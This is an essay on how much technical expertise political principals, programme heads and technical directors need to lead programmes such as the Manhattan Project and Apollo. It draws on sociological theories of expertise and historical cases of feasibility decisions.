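# How Much Technical Expertise Leaders Need to Direct High-Stakes Technology Programmes

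## What the question is and what kinds of knowledge leaders can have

Governments often put large technical programmes under people who could not do the technical work themselves. An Army general with no training in nuclear physics commanded the American atomic bomb programme. A lawyer ran NASA, the American space agency, for most of the years it spent working towards the Moon landings. Neither man could check the calculations behind his programme, but both had to decide which ones to act on, and a great deal of public money and some lives depended on their choices. How much such leaders need to know is an old question in the study of government and a fairly recent one in the sociology of science. It has come up again about the executives and officials who direct the development of artificial intelligence.

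### Three roles and five programmes

"Leader" can refer to different jobs, and arguments about whether leaders need science go wrong when one side has a president in mind and the other a laboratory director. It helps to separate three jobs. The political principal is the elected or appointed leader who authorises a programme, funds it and answers for it. The programme head runs the whole programme day to day, including its money and schedule. The technical director is in charge of its scientific or engineering content.

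The claim that a leader need not be a scientist could be true of the principal but absurd for the technical director, because their roles make different demands. A principal may spend an hour a month on the programme, and has to judge whether the nation should fund it at all. The head works with contractors, officers and scientists every day and has to notice when one of them is promising too much. The technical director has to argue about physics with physicists.

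Five programmes show how differently governments have filled these posts. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Japan in 1945. The Soviet bomb project, which Stalin made an urgent priority in August 1945, tested its first device in 1949. Naval Reactors, a joint office of the US Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, developed the reactors that power American nuclear submarines. Apollo landed astronauts on the Moon between 1969 and 1972. Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020, funded the development and manufacture of COVID-19 vaccines.

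| Programme | Political principal | Programme head | Technical director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Franklin Roosevelt, a former lawyer; from April 1945 Harry Truman, who had no degree | Leslie Groves, Army engineer, trained at West Point | J. Robert Oppenheimer, theoretical physicist, for the design of the bomb |
| Soviet bomb project | Joseph Stalin, who left a seminary without graduating | Lavrentiy Beria, secret-police chief with a technical-school training in building | Igor Kurchatov, nuclear physicist |
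| US Naval Reactors | Harry Truman, when the programme began | Hyman Rickover, naval officer with a master's degree in electrical engineering | In practice Rickover; Theodore Rockwell, a chemical engineer, later held the title |
| Apollo | John F. Kennedy, with a degree in government; then Lyndon Johnson, a former schoolteacher | James Webb, lawyer and former federal budget director, as head of NASA | Nobody singly: Wernher von Braun (doctorate in physics) for the rockets, Robert Gilruth (aeronautical engineer) for the spacecraft |
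| Operation Warp Speed | Donald Trump, with a degree in economics | Gustave Perna, Army general and logistics specialist | Moncef Slaoui, immunologist and former head of vaccines at GlaxoSmithKline |

The table simplifies how the programmes were led. Webb ran the whole agency, while Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general with a master's degree in electrical engineering, ran Apollo itself from 1964. Perna and Slaoui shared command of Warp Speed more than their columns suggest.

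Still, the third column lists no research scientists, and almost everyone in it had relevant training. Groves is a poor example of an untrained boss, though he is the one people usually cite. He was an engineer who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon, and most of the Manhattan Project's money went into building factories. He was a lay leader only in the narrow sense that he could not do original work in the programme's core field. Beria is closer to the popular picture of a non-scientist in charge. He brought the secret police, with its spies' reports and prison labour. An expert leader, by contrast, has done the organisation's core work to a high standard, and the management scholar Amanda Goodall has built a theory on the claim that such people run organisations better.

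### From beer-mat knowledge to original work

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, set out a scale of expertise with finer grades than "scientist" and "non-scientist" in their book *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). Collins spent decades among physicists searching for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space caused by violent events among the stars, so that field can supply an example of each grade.

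The lowest level is what Collins and Evans call beer-mat knowledge. *Spot the physicist*, a review of the book in Physics World, explains it as the level needed for a pub quiz, such as knowing that gravitational waves exist and that Einstein predicted them. The next level is popular understanding, which comes from serious journalism and popular books. Someone at this level can explain that a gravitational-wave detector looks for tiny changes in the length of its arms. The third level is what Collins and Evans call primary source knowledge, which comes from reading the research papers themselves.

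This last level is risky because it feels like expertise. In 1996 the American physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking bursts of gamma rays to gravitational waves that he believed he had detected years before. Collins (2016) recounts in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* that he asked people in the field about the paper and found that nobody else had read it. Weber's standing had sunk so low that his colleagues ignored it. To an outsider the paper looked like a candidate for a Nobel Prize, and an intelligent aide who found it in a library would have had no way of knowing that physicists disregarded it.

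The aide lacks tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how and opinion of a research community. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, holds that people acquire it by living among those who have it. The two higher grades of expertise, contributory and interactional, both depend on it. Contributory expertise is the ability to do original work in a field, such as designing the mirror suspensions of a physics detector. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss a field competently with its practitioners without being able to do the work. Collins's standard example is himself. He could not do a calculation or help to build the apparatus, but after years of conferences and dinners he could talk physics with physicists.

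*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) illustrates this ability with a transcript. In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, then director of LIGO, the American project to build detectors with arms four kilometres long. Drawing on the worries of a disaffected LIGO scientist, Collins told Barish that he could not confidently build $100 million machines until the team had done more basic research on noise in its 40-metre prototype. Barish had a strong answer. He said the prototype had already brought the noise down to the level the big detectors needed, and arms a hundred times longer would provide the remaining sensitivity.

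Collins then asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which builds up more laser light inside the instrument. It had not, and the big detectors would need it. Collins asked whether some noise might therefore depend on the configuration. "Of course," said Barish, but he classed it as technical noise rather than a fundamental obstacle, meaning that it could be removed through hard and boring work.

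A man who had never done gravitational-wave physics had found a gap in the director's argument that mattered to a decision about money. He could not determine how serious the gap was without trusting either Barish or the scientist who disagreed with him. Programme heads are sometimes in roughly the same position.

Collins thinks that interactional expertise is the main part of what managers of large scientific projects know. They have to choose which technologies to pursue, and their scientists have to respect the choice, but the managers seldom contribute to the science from day to day. He also observed that the committees that make such choices, including those at high-level meetings of the US National Science Foundation, do no calculations or experiments. Their members talk, and at most they report what the calculations showed.

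### The gravitational-wave test

Collins tested his own claim with an experiment modelled on Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge questions hidden players and tries to tell who is who. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist each answered in writing. Nine more physicists from the field then read the paired answers without names, knowing that one of the two respondents was Collins, and tried to identify him. Collins reports that seven said they could not tell and two picked him as the real physicist. Crease (2007) notes in *Experts* that Collins had studied no physics beyond A-level, the English school-leaving examination.

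The conditions helped Collins. Collins and Evans acknowledge that they banned mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who supervised a person's doctorate, that they had to edit the answers to remove signs of style, and that Collins had by then spent nearly a decade immersed in the field. The ban on mathematics particularly annoyed the reviewer in Physics World. Collins and Evans had defended it by saying that many physicists hardly need mathematics. The reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist about this, who told him that mathematics was central to his own work.

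The test's ban on mathematics is less of a problem for the study of leaders than for the general theory, since nobody expects a programme head to work through equations in a meeting. But the test cannot show that a person without the mathematics would notice a mathematical mistake, and some of the most important mistakes are mathematical.

Collins ran a more elaborate version in 2015, after several years of attending about one meeting a year. It had eight questions, and markers gave each answer between one and four points, for a maximum of 32. Four gravitational-wave physicists gave their fellow specialists an average of 27 and Collins 25. Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same university department as the specialists scored only 19, barely ahead of two social scientists who knew Collins's work, at 17. The groups were tiny, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that any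 scientist can judge science in general.

The marks that outsiders awarded are even more relevant to leaders, who have to grade answers more often than they have to give them. Two social scientists with no background in the subject gave every group almost the same score, between 17 and 20, failing to distinguish the specialists from the rest. The social scientists who knew Collins's work did far better and came close to the specialists' ranking, giving the specialists and Collins 27 each, the astronomers 23 and their own group 20. Collins believes that recognising a right answer takes nearly as much understanding as giving one. The second group's marks are weak evidence that it may take less than that, though the group had only two markers and they may have recognised his phrasing.

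Interactional expertise also fades. In the 2015 test, Collins was sure that the physicists had misunderstood why one would build a detector underground. His explanation had been correct ten years earlier, but physicists in the field had since changed their minds. A short conversation can correct that kind of lapse. He found it much harder to make up for no longer knowing the people. When the first real detection came in September 2015, he counted 45 scientists writing in the emails he had saved from the first two days, and he roughly knew 20 of them. He estimated that he would have known about 40 a few years before. Without knowing the writers, he could not tell how seriously to take what they wrote. A principal who learned a field well in one decade and relies on that knowledge in the next has the same problem, probably without a test to reveal it.

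### Experience from another field

Most of the people in the table's third column had neither contributory expertise nor ten years of conversation with specialists, but they did have experience of other technical work. Collins and Evans call such experience referred expertise when it helps a person judge or manage work in a different technical field. *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'* (Collins and Sanders, 2007) uses referred and interactional expertise to explain how two directors of large scientific projects could make decisions about sciences in which they had done no research.

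Referred expertise covers two rather different abilities, which Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) later named separately in *Expertise revisited II*. Technical referred expertise is the use of technical knowledge from one field in another, as when someone from high-energy physics works on gravitational waves. It succeeds only if the newcomer also learns to talk the new field's language. Referred discrimination is knowledge of how scientists behave, which a manager can apply in a new field without learning new science. An experienced manager knows that the champion of one approach will often insist that every rival idea is hopeless and that his own is simple and ready to use, and has some sense of when to discount this. Groves's years with building contractors look like a source of this skill.

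People disagree about how far referred expertise can substitute for expertise in the field itself. The reviewer in Physics World thought that Collins and Evans had neglected referred expertise. He argued that a physicist from another speciality would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist who could pass the test, because training in mathematics, instruments and data would matter more than knowing what the specialists were talking about. The astronomers' poor marks in 2015 are some evidence against his view, but they do not refute it, because the test covered knowledge of one field and did not require anyone to find the flaw in a paper.

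Being able to talk a field's language may also not be a good enough reason to put someone in charge. Collins and colleagues say that in many circumstances a purely interactional expert should not exercise the power that goes with a professional scientist's responsibilities. Collins and Evans leave open whether managers are interactional experts or contributory experts drawing on another field. The reviewer of *Rethinking Expertise* in American Scientist (2008) was harsher, objecting that an official facing a real decision cannot learn from the scale which fields are relevant, which experts to trust, or how much interactional expertise would be enough. The objection is fair. The scale can be used to describe what leaders knew, but how much knowledge was enough can be judged only from the record of what they did with it.

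### The dilettante and the expert

The German sociologist Max Weber was pessimistic about a layman's ability to control trained officials. In his work on bureaucracy, published in full only after his death in 1920, he wrote that the political master stands before the trained official as a dilettante before an expert, whether the master is a monarch, a parliament or an elected president. The official has the training and the files, and can withhold the information the master would need to contradict him. Weber made an exception for the business owner, who may know more than any official within his own line of trade.

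Harold Laski, a socialist and political theorist at the London School of Economics, argued in *The limitations of the expert* (Harper's Magazine, December 1930) that experts should advise and laymen who answer to the public should decide. He thought the depth of specialists' knowledge made them slow to accept ideas from outside their own ranks and likely to mistake mastery of the facts for wisdom about what to do with them.

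Weber was describing what happens and Laski was saying what ought to happen, so both could be right, although their positions are often treated as opposed. If both are right, the person who ought to decide would do so only in name. The main question is whether lay leaders can avoid that position, and what they have to know to do it.

Collins and Evans are closer to Laski, but they add a condition. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) points out that politicians usually have to act before scientists agree, so waiting for the experts is seldom an option. Their later work separates the technical side of a public decision, where only people with relevant expertise have a say, from the political side, where having a stake is enough. In a democracy the political side has priority. Collins and colleagues therefore argue that a minister may reject expert advice but may not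 misreport it. Their example is Thabo Mbeki, who as president of South Africa declined to distribute anti-retroviral drugs against AIDS and justified this by citing a scientific dispute he had found on the internet. By then, scientists working on the disease strongly agreed that the drugs were effective. On this view Mbeki was entitled to make the decision but not to present it as a scientific one. To meet the condition, a leader has to know at least what the experts agree on, which already takes more than beer-mat knowledge.

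### The decisions in order

Leaders meet these problems in a rough sequence. Someone has to decide whether an idea is feasible enough to start on, usually when there is the least evidence. From then on, leaders have to weigh advice they cannot check. The principal appoints a programme head, and someone has to decide how the head and the technical director will divide authority. The experts then disagree about which technical method to use, and the head has to back one or pay for several. Later, someone has to declare the system ready and safe to use. The leaders also have to decide what the technology is for, what limits to put on it and when to stop.

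Different decisions in a programme call for different knowledge. Training in physics helps a leader judge whether a chain reaction is possible, but it helps much less in deciding whether to use the resulting bomb against a city. Leaders also can't always make these decisions in order. A programme head may have to choose a route and pay for the factories before anyone has shown that the goal is feasible.

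## Judging whether a programme is feasible enough to start

In the early 1940s Franklin Roosevelt, Joseph Stalin and Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, each had to decide how much of his country's war effort to risk on an atomic bomb that might not work. None of them could have followed the physics. But whether a bomb was feasible depended largely on one number, the critical mass of uranium-235, and governments differed a good deal in how they obtained and used it.

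### The critical mass

Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, a lighter form, or isotope. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three new neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump, most of these neutrons escape through the surface before they hit anything. A bigger lump has less surface relative to its volume, so a smaller share of them escape. At the critical mass, fission produces neutrons as fast as they are lost, and a larger mass can explode.

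Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, gives the formula that physicists used at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. Leaving out a correction factor, the critical radius is

r = (π/√3) × √(F × T ÷ (ν − 1))

where F is the average distance a neutron travels before it causes a fission, T is the average distance before a collision that substantially changes its course, and ν is the number of neutrons that each fission releases. Physicists had a fair idea of ν by 1940, but the distances were harder. They depend on the cross-section, the effective size of the target that a nucleus presents to a neutron, which physicists measure in units called barns. Because mass grows with the cube of the radius, a moderate mistake about the cross-section becomes a very large mistake about the mass. And nobody could measure the cross-section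 of pure uranium-235 directly, because nobody had any.

### From tons to a pound

Early estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb assumed ordinary uranium and ran to tons. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to Roosevelt describing a bomb that a boat might carry into a port but that could well be too heavy for an aircraft. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) recounts how the estimate changed. Early in 1940 Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist at Birmingham University, still thought a bomb would need tons of uranium when Otto Frisch, another refugee, asked him what would happen if they considered only uranium-235.

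In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) estimated the critical size of a uranium sphere in a few lines. They assumed that almost every collision would cause a fission and took the cross-section to be 10 barns, which meant a neutron would travel 2.6 centimetres on average before it hit a nucleus. With 2.3 neutrons from each fission, the critical radius was 0.8 of that distance, or 2.1 centimetres. A sphere that size would weigh about 600 grams, and they suggested a kilogram as a suitable amount for a bomb.

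The fission cross-section of 10 barns was a guess, and it was much too high. Mark Chadwick gives the modern value as about 1.2 barns and the critical mass of a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 as 46 kilograms, more than seventy times the original figure. The true radius is only about four times the one Frisch and Peierls calculated, but mass depends on the cube of the radius, which explains most of the difference. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) defends the guess as not unreasonable at the time, and *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges the analysis fundamentally sound despite the wrong number.

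A government could act on an estimate that bad because the decision depended on a threshold. In 1940 the British needed to know whether the uranium for a bomb, if it exploded at all, would fit in an aircraft or weigh tons. The correct mass, 46 kilograms, makes a sphere about 17 centimetres across, so the uranium would fit in an aircraft by either figure.

The error did affect the schedule. Frisch and Peierls estimated that about 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams of nearly pure uranium-235 a day. At that rate, 600 grams would take six days and 46 kilograms about fifteen months.

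In a second, non-technical paper for officials, Frisch and Peierls wrote that their estimate of the critical size rested on theory that had not been confirmed by experiment, and that a much larger value would make the bomb harder to build. Separating a small amount of uranium-235 would settle the matter, so they asked for that first. A reader with no physics could learn from this which number was in doubt and how to check it. The paper was less reliable outside physics. Frisch and Peierls called the critical size the only uncertainty, and they said the cost of separation was "certainly not prohibitive" while admitting that they had little experience of large chemical plants.

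The British then had other scientists check the number. In 1940 they set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to study whether a bomb was possible. One member, James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, saw that 10 barns did not fit a measurement published in 1939 by the American physicist Merle Tuve, which implied only about 0.4 barns. James Chadwick suspected that Tuve's figure was too low, since the nucleus itself has a cross-section of about 1.7 barns, and he started a programme at Liverpool, with Frisch's help, to measure the true value. By the summer of 1941 the committee's likely value for the critical mass was 9 kilograms and its pessimistic value was 43. Mark Chadwick points out that the early estimates were close to the truth partly by luck, because errors in their inputs cancelled out.

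In August 1941, the physicist Lord Cherwell told Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, that the people working on the atomic bomb put the odds of success within two years at ten to one in favour, according to Margaret Gowing's official history of the British project (1964). Cherwell, who was Churchill's scientific adviser, put the odds no higher than even. He still advised going ahead, and Churchill agreed.

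Without quite planning to, the British had followed a procedure that a lay leader can use. The leader finds out which quantity decides whether the programme is feasible and has people other than its proposers estimate it. The leader then asks what result would change the answer, and pays for the cheapest test that could produce that result before paying for factories. Insisting on these steps takes very little physics, but it does require an adviser who can identify the right quantity.

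### Roosevelt and Bush

The American government had heard about the bomb earlier and made less progress with it. *The Manhattan Project* describes how Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt, presented Einstein's letter to him on 11 October 1939. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, a physicist who directed the National Bureau of Standards. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's 1945 account, within weeks the committee had named both atomic power and a bomb as possibilities and recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for measurements. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist behind Einstein's letter, wanted to go further. In *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* (1939), he proposed building a stack of perhaps 100 tonnes of graphite with uranium oxide embedded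 in it, and he told Briggs that nobody could forecast whether it would work.

These were reasonable experiments, but they would show whether ordinary uranium could sustain a chain reaction with slow neutrons, as in a reactor, not whether a bomb was feasible. A bomb needs fast neutrons, because in a slow reaction the heat pushes the uranium apart before much of it has split. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the American programme did not consider a fast-neutron bomb of uranium-235 for two years, until the British explained it. The committee was slow, as its critics usually say, but it had also failed to identify the number that mattered. Roosevelt could hardly have noticed this, because from the White House the committee would have looked like a group of experts doing research on uranium.

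Vannevar Bush, the electrical engineer who ran the government's wartime research office, was in a better position to notice. The National Academy of Sciences had reviewed uranium for him twice in 1941, and neither report gave him much to act on. The earlier one, Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee*, estimated that bombs could hardly be expected before 1945. In July, days after the second report had disappointed him, Bush received a draft of the British findings. According to the US Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, the British had concluded that the critical mass was ten kilograms, that existing aircraft could carry a bomb, and that building one would take about two years. It adds that the findings were influential because Bush and Roosevelt knew the scientists behind them by reputation. Briggs had also received the findings, but filed them away without showing them to his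 scientists. According to Ord, they learned of the British results only after Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied.

Bush wanted an independent check on the British claims, so he asked a new Academy committee, under the physicist Arthur Compton, to work out the critical mass and the destructive power. But he went to Roosevelt before Compton had finished.

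Bush met Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace on 9 October 1941. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Bush summarised the British findings, discussed a bomb's possible cost and timescale, and stressed how uncertain all of this was. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible on research and development but not to begin production without his permission. He asked Bush to find out whether a bomb could be built and at what price. Roosevelt said he could find the money, and asked for a draft letter so that he could approach the British government at the highest level.

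Roosevelt left the physics and engineering to Bush, but kept the decision to start production and limited discussion of policy to a handful of people. Smyth adds that by December the president was responsible for the international side, with Bush handling only technical liaison. Roosevelt could do his part without understanding nuclear cross-sections, but he had to understand that the case was still unproven, and Bush seems to have made that clear. Cameron Reed, a physicist who has studied the project's papers, notes that the official historians place the basic decision to proceed at this meeting.

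Compton's committee reported on 6 November that the critical mass was between 2 and 100 kilograms (National Academy of Sciences, 1941), a range that would have looked useless in most engineering projects. The committee explained that the range was so wide because experimenters had seen fast neutrons split nuclei in ordinary uranium but could not be sure which isotope was splitting. If it was mainly uranium-235, that isotope's cross-section was about 3 barns and the critical mass was small. If much of the splitting was in uranium-238, the uranium-235 cross-section could be as low as 0.5 barns and the critical mass would be far larger. Measurements on perhaps a hundredth of a gram of separated uranium-235 would show which was right.

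The committee also said that the question of the exact size within this range was "not one of major importance", because a larger bomb would do more damage. That was right for the decision to start, but less true for the people who later had to make the uranium. Mark Chadwick describes the mood at Los Alamos rising and falling as the estimates changed.

The committee asked for "some millions of dollars" to begin with and advised against spending large sums until engineers had built trial separators and physicists had tested samples of separated uranium-235. By June 1942 Bush was asking Roosevelt to approve an $85 million plan for plants and pilot plants, and Roosevelt wrote "OK" on the covering letter. In December Bush recommended that the president request at least $315 million from Congress (Bush 1942, *Present Status and Future Program*). The sums grew as the evidence improved, though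 the war also pushed them up. Roosevelt had already written in March that time was "very much of the essence" (Roosevelt 1942, *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*). In the same note he agreed to hand the work to the War Department, provided that Bush was satisfied with the Army's secrecy. The department later put Leslie Groves in charge.

The experts badly underestimated the cost. Compton's committee expected a separation plant to cost between $50 million and $100 million. Ord puts spending over the last three years of the project at $1.8 billion and attributes about 60 per cent of the whole budget to separating isotopes, so separation cost roughly ten times the committee's upper figure. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Americans built several kinds of plant at once and the committee had called its figures only the roughest estimates. Still, a lay leader who is comfortable with budgets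 but not with physics may well trust the cost estimate more, even though the physics was more reliable in 1941.

### Speer and Heisenberg

The German army had been sponsoring fission research since 1939. In the winter of 1941–42 its weapons office concluded that a bomb could not come soon enough to affect the war, and handed control of the research to a civilian council. An army report from February 1942 put the critical mass at roughly 10 to 100 kilograms, much like Compton's range, so German officials had a usable estimate, at least on paper.

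Speer, an architect by training, turned to nuclear research in the spring of 1942. His account in *Inside the Third Reich* (1970) deserves some caution, because he wrote it long afterwards and had an obvious interest in how he appeared. On 4 June 1942, at a meeting in Berlin, he heard Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent physicist in the German project, and asked him how nuclear physics could be used to make a bomb. Heisenberg replied that nothing in theory prevented it, but that production would take at least two years even with full support.

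Speer asked the physicists what they needed. A few weeks later they requested several hundred thousand marks and small quantities of metals. Speer was surprised by how little they wanted and suggested one or two million marks, but they could not use it. In the autumn he asked again about timing, and they told him to expect nothing for three or four years. He ended the bomb project and approved work on a reactor instead.

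Compton's committee had given almost the same timetable. It thought bombs might be available in significant numbers within three or four years if the United States made every possible effort, and the Americans bombed Hiroshima three years and nine months after its report. Speer was sure the war would be over by then, and for Germany it was. American leaders worried that Germany might build a bomb first. Much of the difference between the two decisions came from these beliefs about the war, on which physicists had no special expertise.

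The American belief about the German programme was wrong. A note in *The Manhattan Project* says that the programme never got beyond the laboratory and had foundered by mid-1942, but that the United States had little reliable intelligence about it until late in the war. In 1940, Frisch and Peierls had proposed an easy way to investigate, by checking on German purchases of uranium and locating Klaus Clusius, who had invented what they thought was the best method of isotope separation.

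Historians disagree about what held Germany back. Paul Lawrence Rose, in *Heisenberg and the Nazi Atomic Bomb Project* (1998), blames a physics error, arguing that Heisenberg thought a bomb would need tons of uranium-235. Rose relies heavily on conversations that the British secretly recorded at Farm Hall, the country house where they held captured German scientists in 1945. On the night the scientists heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg used a faulty argument to estimate that a bomb would need about a ton. But the chemist Otto Hahn reminded him that he used to speak of 50 kilograms, and about a week later Heisenberg gave his colleagues a lecture with a much better estimate.

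Thomas Powers, in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), thinks that Heisenberg understood enough and deliberately stressed the difficulties so that officials would lose interest. This would explain the tiny request for money. But most of the testimony about his motives dates from after the war, when German physicists had good reasons to remember them that way.

Mark Walker's *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989) gives more weight to time and resources. Germany was fighting the Soviet Union and could not easily spare industrial capacity for a weapon that might arrive too late. Walker's account looks the strongest, mainly because the army had pulled back months before Heisenberg spoke to Speer. The scientists' framing may still have mattered in June, when Speer, as minister, was trying to give them money.

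Speer had no way to find out what Heisenberg believed. He asked about time and money, as a good manager would, but his memoir does not show him asking what the answers depended on. Field Marshal Erhard Milch, who was also at the meeting, reportedly asked how big a bomb would have to be to destroy a city, and Heisenberg compared it to a pineapple. An aircraft could carry a bomb that small. The same discovery had prompted the British effort, but nobody at the meeting seems to have pursued it. When Speer wanted to check the timetable in the autumn, he went back to the same physicists. Bush, by contrast, could compare the British report with the conclusions of Compton's committee.

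### Stalin, Beria and Kurchatov

Soviet leaders had many estimates from others but did not know whether to believe them. According to the Department of Energy, discussion of the MAUD findings inside the British government probably first alerted Soviet intelligence. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) follows what Moscow did with the reports, which began to arrive in the autumn of 1941. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret-police chief, suspected that they might have been planted to trick the Soviet Union into wasting resources it badly needed against the German invasion.

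In the spring of 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young physicist who knew nothing about Beria's spies, wrote to Stalin that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission. He took the silence to mean that the Americans were working on it in secret. That autumn Stalin's government ordered uranium research to resume on a small scale.

Someone who could judge the reports still had to read them. Early in 1943 Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister then overseeing the work, let the physicist Igor Kurchatov study them in the Kremlin. Kurchatov could compare them with what Soviet physicists had already worked out. In March he wrote that the material seemed to describe real research, but that he could not verify many important points because the Soviet Union lacked the equipment. He pointed out where it contradicted Soviet expectations, such as the British preference for a separation method that his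 colleagues had thought less promising. He also listed questions for the spies to answer.

This was a sensible way to handle the files, except that Kurchatov had a conflict of interest. He was judging whether a bomb was feasible, and that same month he became scientific head of the project to build it. Stalin limited the damage this could do by committing very little to the project, which by Ord's count had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943.

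Stalin gave the bomb priority after Hiroshima, when the Americans had already shown that it could be built. As head of the Soviet programme, Beria still had to work out whether his physicists were telling him the truth about their progress.

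## Weighing advice the leader cannot check

Beria could not redo his physicists' calculations, and few leaders of technical programmes can. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in the 1980s that a layperson who relies on an expert must do so blindly. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, Alvin Goldman (2001) replied that people who cannot judge a claim may still have good reasons to believe one expert over another. He considered a listener who hears two apparent experts contradict each other and knows too little to have an opinion. He listed five kinds of evidence this listener could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of the two, their interests and biases, and their track records.

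### Five kinds of evidence

Experts' arguments give a lay leader limited help, because most steps in a technical argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether they are true. The leader can still see how well each expert handles objections. If one answers them all and the other keeps running out of answers, the first probably knows more. This test fails when the weaker scientist is good at debating, and Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may come from practice.

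Agreement among experts seems safer, but counting heads can mislead. Suppose an adviser would endorse a claim 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. The endorsement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 80/20, or four. If a second expert agrees, the leader should multiply the odds again, by

P(second agrees, given that the first agrees and the claim is true) ÷ P(second agrees, given that the first agrees and the claim is false)

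If the second expert ran her own experiment and is just as reliable, this ratio is also four, and the odds rise sixteenfold in total. If she follows the first expert nine times out of ten whether he is right or wrong, the ratio is 0.9/0.9, or one, and her agreement adds nothing, nor would that of a thousand more followers like her. The ratio comes from Goldman, but the numbers are only illustrative. The second opinion is worth having if she might have noticed a mistake by the first expert, either by running her own test or by looking hard for flaws in his reasoning. A leader who receives a letter with twenty signatures seldom knows how many of the signatories did either.

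Appraisals by other experts include degrees, prizes and senior posts. Goldman treats these as another form of agreement, because the people who award them check that a candidate has mastered the field's accepted methods and facts. These appraisals therefore have the same weakness as other agreement among experts. They also describe a person's general standing, and an eminent physicist can be wrong about a particular machine.

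An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. But both experts may have something to gain, or a whole field may exaggerate its results to win money, in which case asking more people from the field will not help. Experts with no financial stake can also be biased. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, drawing on psychological studies, that experts are open to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

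Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people can work out when the next solar eclipse will reach Santa Fe, but anyone there on the day can see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. An expert who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something. Track records help less with new programmes. In 1941 nobody had a record of building atomic bombs, so leaders had to rely on records in other work and guess how well they carried over.

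Goldman himself called his conclusions mixed. All five kinds of evidence also take some knowledge to use. The leader has to know which past successes are relevant and whether two experts who agree worked independently.

### Lindemann and Tizard

Winston Churchill had relied on the Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann for scientific advice since long before the war. Lindemann, who became Lord Cherwell in 1941, put the odds of an atomic bomb no higher than even. His great rival was Sir Henry Tizard, a chemist whose committee had brought radar into Britain's air defences. The two had been friends until they both served on that committee in the 1930s. The physicist and novelist C. P. Snow described the committee's meetings in *Science and Government* (1961). In a passage that the blog Chicago Boyz reproduces, two other members listen in disbelief while Lindemann scorns every decision that Tizard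 has made or might make.

On 30 March 1942, Lindemann sent Churchill a memorandum in favour of "de-housing" German workers (Cherrett, 2022, *'Area Bombing' gets scientific support*). His argument was a short calculation. German raids on British cities suggested that a ton of bombs on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. A bomber would drop about 40 tons before being shot down, so each could make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless. Britain expected to build 10,000 heavy bombers by the middle of 1943. If even half their bombs fell on Germany's 58 largest towns, where about 22 million people lived, most of those people would lose their homes. Lindemann thought this would break the German people's spirit.

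According to Snow, Tizard calculated that the estimate of houses destroyed was five times too high, and Patrick Blackett, a physicist advising the navy, independently put it at six times too high. Snow added that a survey after the war showed it was ten times too high. Tizard (1942), in *Minute, Henry Tizard to Lord Cherwell, 20/4/42*, also told Lindemann that he did not think the policy could be decisive before mid-1943.

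Churchill could have questioned this sum without knowing any physics. It multiplied a few quantities, and he could have asked which was the least certain. One was the share of bombs that would land on houses, and he had already been warned about bombing accuracy. In August 1941 David Butt, of Lindemann's own office, had studied photographs from night raids and found that only about one in three of the crews who claimed to have attacked their targets had come within five miles of them. The Centre for Scientific Archives (2024) lists the accuracy of British bombing among the subjects on which Lindemann challenged accepted views.

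A leader could also have asked whether the number of homeless people was a good measure of Germany's ability to go on fighting, as Lindemann needed it to be. Lindemann drew on Solly Zuckerman and J. D. Bernal's study of the effects of German raids on Hull and Birmingham before they had finished it. In April they reported that they had found no evidence of panic in either city.

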